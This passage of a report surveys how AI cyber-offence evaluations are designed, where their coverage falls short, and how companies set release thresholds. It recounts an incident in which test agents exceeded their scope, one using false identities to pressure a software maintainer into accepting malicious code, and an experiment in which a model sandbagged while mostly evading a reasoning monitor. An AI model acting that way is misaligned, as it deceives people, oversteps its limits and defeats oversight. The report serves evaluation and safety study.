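| Reconnaissance | No research from public sources | No tests before or after a break-in | Under-researched |
| Avoiding detection | – | No tests | Under-researched |
| Keeping access | – | No tests | Under-researched |
| Moving through a network | Some techniques missing | No tests | – |
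| Attacks that use published flaws | – | No tests | – |
| Hardest levels | No nation-state tasks | Harder tests needed | – |

The British institute wrote in one place that it had not assessed malicious code and in another that two tasks tested it. Both statements can be true, since two tasks are too few to support a result and the institute published no results for malicious code.

Attackers asked AI models for help with these kinds of work, which testers rarely measured. Google's records of real misuse, which Rodriguez and colleagues sort by phase, include requests for help with researching a target organisation's staff, making fraudulent business emails more persuasive and studying detection software. The records don't show whether the answers helped.

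### Gaps that have narrowed

Coverage has improved most for movement through networks, which ranges such as The Last Ones and Zero Energy require. The British institute had also wanted more tests involving Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions across a company's computers. Irregular's CyScenarioBench now requires agents to work out which Active Directory systems trust each other. Attacks that use published flaws are no longer a gap, because ExploitBench and ExploitGym consist of them.

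Social engineering has gone from no tests to a few. CyScenarioBench includes simulated employees for an agent to deceive, and in some scenarios the agent must find login details in recordings of simulated meetings. According to Irregular, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on the benchmark, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. These figures combine every skill that the scenarios require, and Irregular gives no separate result for deceiving employees, so readers cannot tell how good Astra was at it.

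Researching a real organisation from public sources remains largely untested. The targets in Zero Energy, CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber have no real staff or public history for an agent to study. Tests now cover much of the reconnaissance done inside a target. In CyScenarioBench, for example, an agent has to systematically search simulated companies' websites and internal wikis, which leak useful information.

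The o1 report's only evidence about avoiding detection came from o1-preview, an older OpenAI model that could warn users that a technique it recommended might set off an alert and advise them on avoiding this. The British institute thought that o1 could probably do the same. But giving such advice is much easier than staying hidden throughout an operation. Irregular now scores evasion separately, and Astra barely improved on Sol's evasion score. CyScenarioBench also has monitoring tools that respond to what the agent does.

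Some FrontierCyber challenges require the agent to keep its access to a device after the device restarts. This tests only part of the skill, because a security team would also search for the intruder and try to remove it.

In FrontierCyber, Irregular also has agents attack physical phones and routers, which neither institute listed as a gap. On one up-to-date phone, Astra found a flaw that let an app change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. Evaluators can list only the gaps they have thought of, so their lists may be incomplete.

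Testing of malware development has progressed the least. Rodriguez and colleagues gave it its own score in 2025, but Irregular left it out of SOLVE+ and reported no malware category for Astra. None of OpenAI's six new benchmarks test it either. Agents sometimes build their own tools while attacking a cyber range, as the Astra models did in Zero Energy, but that work isn't scored separately when they solve the range.

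### Gaps that remain

Evaluators have known for some time that their tests lack active defenders. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that CTFs represent defensive monitoring poorly and that AISI was building ranges with defensive tools. Seventeen months later, AISI acknowledged that its ranges still lacked such tools. Zero Energy has since added automated protection, but no team investigates the alerts. Automated tools can block an action, but a good security team can also suspect an intrusion, search for the intruder and change the network during the attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, which compares runs with and without a defender, is still an exception.

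Only a few published tests cover industrial systems. One is AISI's Cooling Tower, which a version of Mythos Preview has completed. Alias Robotics' *Case Studies* reports that the company's own agent competed in a 2025 contest on industrial systems organised by the security company Dragos. The agent completed 32 of the 34 challenges without human help before its operators paused it at hour 24. It led for a time and finished in the top ten. This is a vendor's account of its own product. Both the contest and Cooling Tower simulate industrial environments, so neither result shows what an agent could do to real machinery. The company Irregular plans to extend FrontierCyber to embedded systems, the small computers built into other equipment.

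Most tests also give one agent one target. An attacker could instead divide an operation among several agents, or run many copies of one agent against many organisations. Irregular acknowledges that CyScenarioBench does not yet fully cover operations divided among several agents. Rodriguez and colleagues proposed measuring how well a model can repeat a task across targets, but they published success rates on separate challenges.

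The last large gap is in testing how people perform when they work with models. In 2024, the American institute suggested that expert operators use the models during tests, and the British one planned uplift studies. AISI has since commissioned the randomised trial that RAND reported, but its participants used assistants from 2025 rather than newer ones.

Irregular wants to use CyScenarioBench to distinguish models that speed up skilled attackers from models that let unskilled people attack at all. But results from agents working alone support only a guess about how much a model would help either group, because an expert might get a stuck agent working again and a novice might not notice that an agent has gone wrong.

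### Why these areas are hard to test

Testing social engineering requires someone to deceive. Evaluators cannot ethically test it on people who have not consented, and volunteers who know about the test are likely to be more suspicious than ordinary employees. Simulated employees avoid both problems, but the designer has to decide how easily they are fooled, which strongly affects the score.

Some tests need more than an isolated virtual machine. AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and researching a real organisation would require even wider access. Tests on phones and routers need a laboratory. Irregular had to build racks of devices, a reliable way to reset them and controls on their network connections. Testers also need a separate phone for each parallel run, because they can't copy a phone as they would a virtual machine.

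Other skills are hard to test because success is difficult to check automatically. Software can immediately check whether an agent has found a flag, but it is much harder to check whether a research file on a company is accurate and useful, or whether a competent analyst would have noticed an intruder. Irregular plans to make stealth checkable in FrontierCyber by requiring agents to reach an objective without triggering specified alerts or leaving certain entries in logs. This would make scoring objective, but only for the traces the designers specified, and a human analyst might notice something else.

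The highest levels on the British institute's difficulty scale assume the resources of a state, which is partly why the institute finds them so hard to test automatically. Evaluators have far fewer resources. In the o1 tests, the two institutes spent much less than it would have cost to have people do the same tasks, and they warned that this lower spending might understate the model's abilities. Zero Energy took months to build but represents only one small network, while a state could attack many networks at once and keep trying for years.

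Evaluators also have little time to test a model before its release. The British institute said that time constraints were one reason it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. Under a deadline, evaluators are likely to prefer existing tests that can be scored automatically, which helps to explain why suites have so many tests of finding and exploiting flaws.

### The incident AISI disclosed in August 2026

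In July 2026, AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new range with an existing one. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour and reviewed the records of all 122.

AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread over 10 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances, but AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. Internet access was part of the setup, so the agents did not break out of their isolated environments, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also notes.

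Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The other nine runs with such actions must therefore be Mythos 5's. That is 21% of its 43 runs, compared with 3% of Sol's 35. The remaining five models took no such actions in their 44 combined runs. These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would behave this way elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Some agents left accounts and materials online that later agents found and reused, and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort.

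AISI identifies several causes. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. The mistaken instructions do not fully explain the behaviour, since some agents with the information they needed behaved the same way. AISI also cannot say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

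The incident provided unplanned evidence about two of the rarely tested areas. An agent tried social engineering to reach a technical goal without being asked to. AISI had not previously seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way. Separate agents also shared resources, although nobody had set them up as a team. One failed attempt at social engineering is little evidence of how persuasive the model is, but it shows that agents may try persuasion when they struggle to find a technical route. A range without people removes that option, so its results could understate what an agent would attempt in a real organisation.

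### How testing rules changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, the institute had by then completed the first phase of its security work, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It could resume most evaluation activity. It had made three changes:

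- **Internet access:** AISI controls connections more tightly, and staff must justify giving agents access.
- **Live monitoring:** new monitoring can flag or block actions outside the scope of a test as they happen.
- **Test design:** designers assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and they limit in advance what it could do. AISI is also adding checks that each task is correctly specified and has a solution by the intended route.

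Other organisations were tightening their rules too. In August, OpenAI restricted testing of Astra, then unreleased, because of security concerns (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*). In November, the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) for anyone who tests agents' cyber abilities. It recommends limited permissions, login details that expire quickly and shutdown procedures that testers have tried in advance. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or its built-in safeguards. By that standard, telling the agents to leave real people alone would not have been enough to make AISI's July test safe.

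### What the new limits mean for coverage

Restricting agents' internet access should make some scores more trustworthy. Agents in CAISI's evaluations searched the web for published solutions, which they cannot do if they can reach only the sites they need for downloading tools. Evaluators may therefore lose little by restricting access in tests of finding and exploiting flaws.

Reconnaissance and social engineering are much harder to test. An agent needs information about a real organisation to research it, but open internet access would also let it contact the people it finds. Evaluators could instead give agents a saved, read-only copy of selected public pages, which would preserve much of the research task and prevent contact. The copy would become outdated, and evaluators would have to choose what to include. For tests of persuasion, the practical choices are simulated people or volunteers.

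Restrictions also make failures harder to interpret. The Astra models solved Zero Energy without internet access, so their success is clear despite the restriction. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had needed a tool that was unavailable in the range, its failures would partly reflect the rules of the test.

If a live monitor stops an agent that is about to contact a real person, evaluators should count the blocked run separately from failures, as they can with refusals.

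AISI's new check that tasks are solvable is hardest to apply to the most demanding tests. The check is a sensible precaution, because AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards more "transgressive" solutions. But Zero Energy and most FrontierCyber challenges have no planted route, so their designers cannot be sure in advance that any route exists. Some of FrontierCyber's unsolved elite challenges may be impossible. Tests at this level are needed to find the limits of the strongest models, but agents are also most likely to run out of permitted options in them. Evaluators will need containment that works even when the agent keeps looking for a way around the rules, which makes these already scarce tests more expensive.

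## From test coverage to decisions about release

AI companies use test results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs. Many have frameworks with capability thresholds, which call for further testing or stronger protection when a model reaches one. Gaps in coverage matter most when a company concludes that its model is below a threshold, because the model may be able to cause serious harm by a route that nobody tested. Supporting that conclusion requires tests of every such route, whereas one convincing success can show that a model is dangerous even if the testers skipped many areas.

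Failures are also weaker evidence than successes within a single area. If an agent fails n independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 41 failures, the rate could be as high as 7%, and an attacker with a private copy of the target can try hundreds of times.

### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical"

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold if it meets either of two conditions:

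- **Exploits for unknown flaws:** without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits of all severity levels.
- **Whole attacks:** given only a high-level goal, it can devise novel attack strategies against hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish.

OpenAI acted before it had evidence that Astra met either one. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), when the company could not rule out the Critical level in August, it tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Under a rule like this, a gap in coverage leads to more caution, because a company cannot rule out what it has not tested. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold, and it released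 the model two days later.

The best evidence concerned the first condition. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. That version turned out to lack some of the browser's normal protections, so the experts asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user account, all within 12 hours.

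OpenAI also built a benchmark called Sandbox Bench from 22 targets similar to software in its internal systems. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown. Astra succeeded on 10 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

Even this threshold requires broad coverage, because it includes the word "many". OpenAI describes only two expert-led attacks on hardened products, and Irregular, which used different targets, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one. Browsers and operating systems are among the most closely studied software, so a model that can break them can probably break much else, but OpenAI still had to extrapolate from two products to "many".

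OpenAI gave much less evidence for the second condition. The closest was Astra's result on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, but success in those simulated networks does not show that the strategies were novel or the targets hardened. The browser and operating-system tests began with only a goal, but each ended with the compromise of one product rather than an organisation. OpenAI's summary of the rating describes only the first condition. AISI's later Zero Energy runs, which gave Astra only an objective, fit the second condition better, but they came after the release.

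OpenAI released Astra because it judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) links the rating to stronger protections against misuse and against harmful actions the model might take without a malicious user. OpenAI initially gave a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions.

Showing that safeguards prevent severe harm is hard for the same reason as showing that a model is incapable of it, because both claims have to hold for every route to that harm. On OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Other safeguards back up those refusals, but test prompts can cover only the kinds of misuse that testers thought of.

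OpenAI's threat model includes disruption of industrial systems and a major intrusion into international finance. None of the cyber benchmarks in the system card specifically covers either scenario. The company says it assesses whether Astra makes each scenario easier to carry out, including whether it helps sustain an intrusion, but its published results mostly concern finding and exploiting flaws.

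### Thresholds at other companies

Most companies set limits on capabilities rather than on risk itself or the computing power used in training. Frontier Model Forum describes this as a compromise, because risk is hard to estimate reliably and computing power is a poor guide to danger. Most frameworks have some version of two thresholds, one for models that significantly help people with little expertise and one for models that carry out attacks from start to finish on their own.

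The wording still differs enough to require different tests. The forum's February 2026 comparison included these thresholds:

| Company | Threshold | Tests it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Helping a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Vulnerability research, exploit development and uplift studies |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | All costly phases of such attacks, plus estimates of harm |
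| Meta, first | Automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network | Hardened cyber ranges |
| Meta, second | Finding and exploiting critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them | Real products |
| Meta, third | Widespread economic damage through fraud and scams at scale | Social engineering |

OpenAI's six new benchmarks would help with Meta's second threshold but provide almost no evidence about its third.

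In the same comparison, Anthropic's threshold was the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, for example through new exploit chains, complex malware or hard-to-detect network intrusions. Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now has no cyber threshold. The version that took effect in July has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's latest risk report has no chapter or formal rating for offensive cyber, even though cyber drove more of the changes in the document than any other subject.

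A cyber score does not by itself cross a threshold in Anthropic's main policy, but it can influence the company's decisions in other ways. To comply with a Californian law, Anthropic publishes a separate framework that includes cyber offence and a tiered system for evaluating models. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that, for its Fable 5 model, Anthropic also varies its safeguards according to whether cyber activity is prohibited, high-risk dual use (useful to both attackers and defenders), low-risk dual use or benign.

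Cyber remains one of three kinds of misuse in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now at version 3.1, alongside harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Google DeepMind applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.

Under DeepMind's February wording, broad test coverage matters even for showing that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's first condition concerns a specific ability, so a few impressive exploits can provide much of the evidence that a model meets it. DeepMind's threshold concerns added expected harm, which could come from a model that helps moderately with many phases of an attack without spectacular success in any of them. A suite that tested only exploit development could miss such a model.

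### The argument that a model is incapable

A company that places its model below a threshold can defend the decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a version called an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

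Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out such an argument for cyber. It proceeds like this:

1. The developer divides cyber risk into conventional attacks, which resemble known ones, and novel attacks.
2. For conventional attacks, it lists "risk models", each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
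3. It chooses proxy tasks, which stand in for the real activity, and sets a limit on performance. The example uses one set of capture-the-flag tasks for finding flaws and another for exploiting them. The model must not raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
4. It decides how to run the tasks, for instance with an agent working alone, an agent under human oversight, or people using the model.
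5. It runs the tests and argues that they brought out the model's full ability.

Testers cannot list novel attacks in advance, so Goemans and colleagues address them through monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.

Four steps for conventional attacks depend on coverage:

| Step | What the developer has to claim | How the claim can fail |
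|---|---|---|
| Risk models | The list includes the relevant attacks, or at least the easiest | The model is strong in an area that nobody listed |
| Proxy tasks | Failure on the tasks implies failure in a real attack | The tasks are unrepresentative, or the developer chose ones its model does badly on |
| Test setups | They include the ways attackers would use the model | A skilled attacker builds a better agent |
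| Full ability | Testers got the model's best performance | Attackers have better data, or the model deliberately does badly |

As a shortcut for the first step, the template starts with the easiest harmful attacks. Goemans and colleagues reason that if a model cannot help with these, it is unlikely to be a serious concern anywhere else. This saves a great deal of testing, but it works only if attacks that are easy for people are also easy for models and a model's skills in different areas improve together. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Astra both scored very unevenly across areas, so a developer needs to find the easiest attack in each area, not just the easiest one overall. The worked example follows only one risk model through to the end, so a full safety case would repeat the process for phishing, malware and the other risks.

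Small doubts about individual claims also add up. The template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions assign probabilities. Suppose a safety case needs ten claims and the developer is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the developer should be only about 60% sure that all ten are true.

The last step in the table has become harder to defend since 2024. Goemans and colleagues considered it very unlikely that models of the time could sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform in a test. In 2026, OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had sandbagged. The monitor caught nearly all of the questions Sol had sandbagged.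 OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it tried to sandbag covertly.

These experiments tested what Astra could do when told to sandbag, not whether it tends to sandbag unprompted. Sandbagging can only make a model look weaker, so the possibility of it undermines claims that a model lacks a capability but does not undermine the Critical rating. Ordinary refusals can also make a model look weaker. In its biology tests, OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper estimate of ability, and evaluators could do the same when arguing that a model lacks a cyber capability.

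Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for safety cases of this kind. Their template cannot remove that uncertainty, but it requires developers to state which attacks they considered and why they think the list is long enough.

### The limited tests of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by 27 July. Anyone can copy published weights, so a developer cannot effectively withdraw them. UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment on 23 July, four days before the deadline.

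NIST explains that the two bodies could run only a selection of tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. They ran ExploitBench, which tests exploit development, and The Last Ones, which tests a whole attack on a simulated company network. AISI normally also uses its narrow tasks, and it planned to run them once the model's weights were public.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
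|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | – |
| Flaws on which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41, on average |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Full solves of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | – | 6 or 7 of 10 |

UK AISI and CAISI drew limited conclusions from this evidence. They found that Kimi K3 performed well below the leading models on both tests and above GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model. They did not conclude that Kimi K3 was safe to release. They called the assessment preliminary, noted the wider margin of error in its overall score, and listed the ways in which The Last Ones is easier than a real network.

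According to UK AISI and CAISI, the one full solve indicated that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The 41 failures to run its own code support a much weaker claim, because they all concern one piece of software. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either test. Neither test measured how well the model could deceive people, evade an active security team or find a way into a network from outside.

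TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the model's weights. Goemans and colleagues had warned that a safety case for an open model needs more foresight because the developer cannot effectively take the model offline if the argument turns out to be wrong. Outside testers had less coverage of Kimi K3 than usual before its release, even though the release was harder to reverse than most.

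In October, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it also planned to publish, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Testers would need broad coverage to check this, because a lower score in exploit development would not show that the model had become worse at phishing or reconnaissance. They would also need to test whether further training restores the lost skills, because anyone with the weights can train the model further.

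### Capability and risk

Even complete test coverage would not show how much harm a model is likely to cause. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that capability scores cannot measure risk by themselves. Risk assessment normally involves identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating its consequences. A benchmark identifies a hazard and provides part of the frequency estimate, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. Whether they adopt it also depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets, needs little expertise, and helps them get past defences. The damage depends on who the attackers are, whether the attack is new, and how many more people can now carry it out.

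Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models can write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Another organisation's count fell sharply that year, which it attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that attackers were probably not limited by their ability to write the emails, though they accept that slow adoption could also explain the figures.

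Testers may have measured the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an argument by Cormac Herley that some scammers deliberately make their emails look suspicious, so that only the most gullible people reply. A test that rewards polished emails would then be a poor proxy for what those scammers want.

In a case study, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 realistic technical questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot. Models usually answered, and their answers were moderately accurate, but the researchers rated the risk as only moderate because the answers gave attackers limited advantages. The question set also had coverage gaps, with no questions on initial access or lateral movement.

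The evidence on adoption has changed since then. Google's threat researchers described attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale" in May 2026, so the unremarkable phishing figures of 2023 are a poor guide to current risk. Capability is still distinct from risk, and a ranking by capability alone leaves out how much control developers have over the use of their models. Kimi K3 is much less capable of cyberattacks than Astra, but anyone with suitable hardware can run it beyond its developer's control, while OpenAI can monitor Astra's users and restrict the model's most dangerous functions.

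The best reply is that capability tests are one input to a decision, and the only direct evidence about a new model before its release. Nobody outside the company has been able to use the model in an attack yet, so there are no records of its adoption or impact. Companies can use threat modelling and records of how attackers used earlier models, but these support only a forecast. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative limit on risk because they thought nobody could reliably evaluate a numerical one.

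This reply justifies using capability tests, but not treating a low score as proof of low risk. A company can collect some of the missing evidence by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI restricts access to Astra's cyber functions, which lets it see how people use them before it widens access. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses this opportunity once they are out, so its release decision depends more on what testers covered beforehand.
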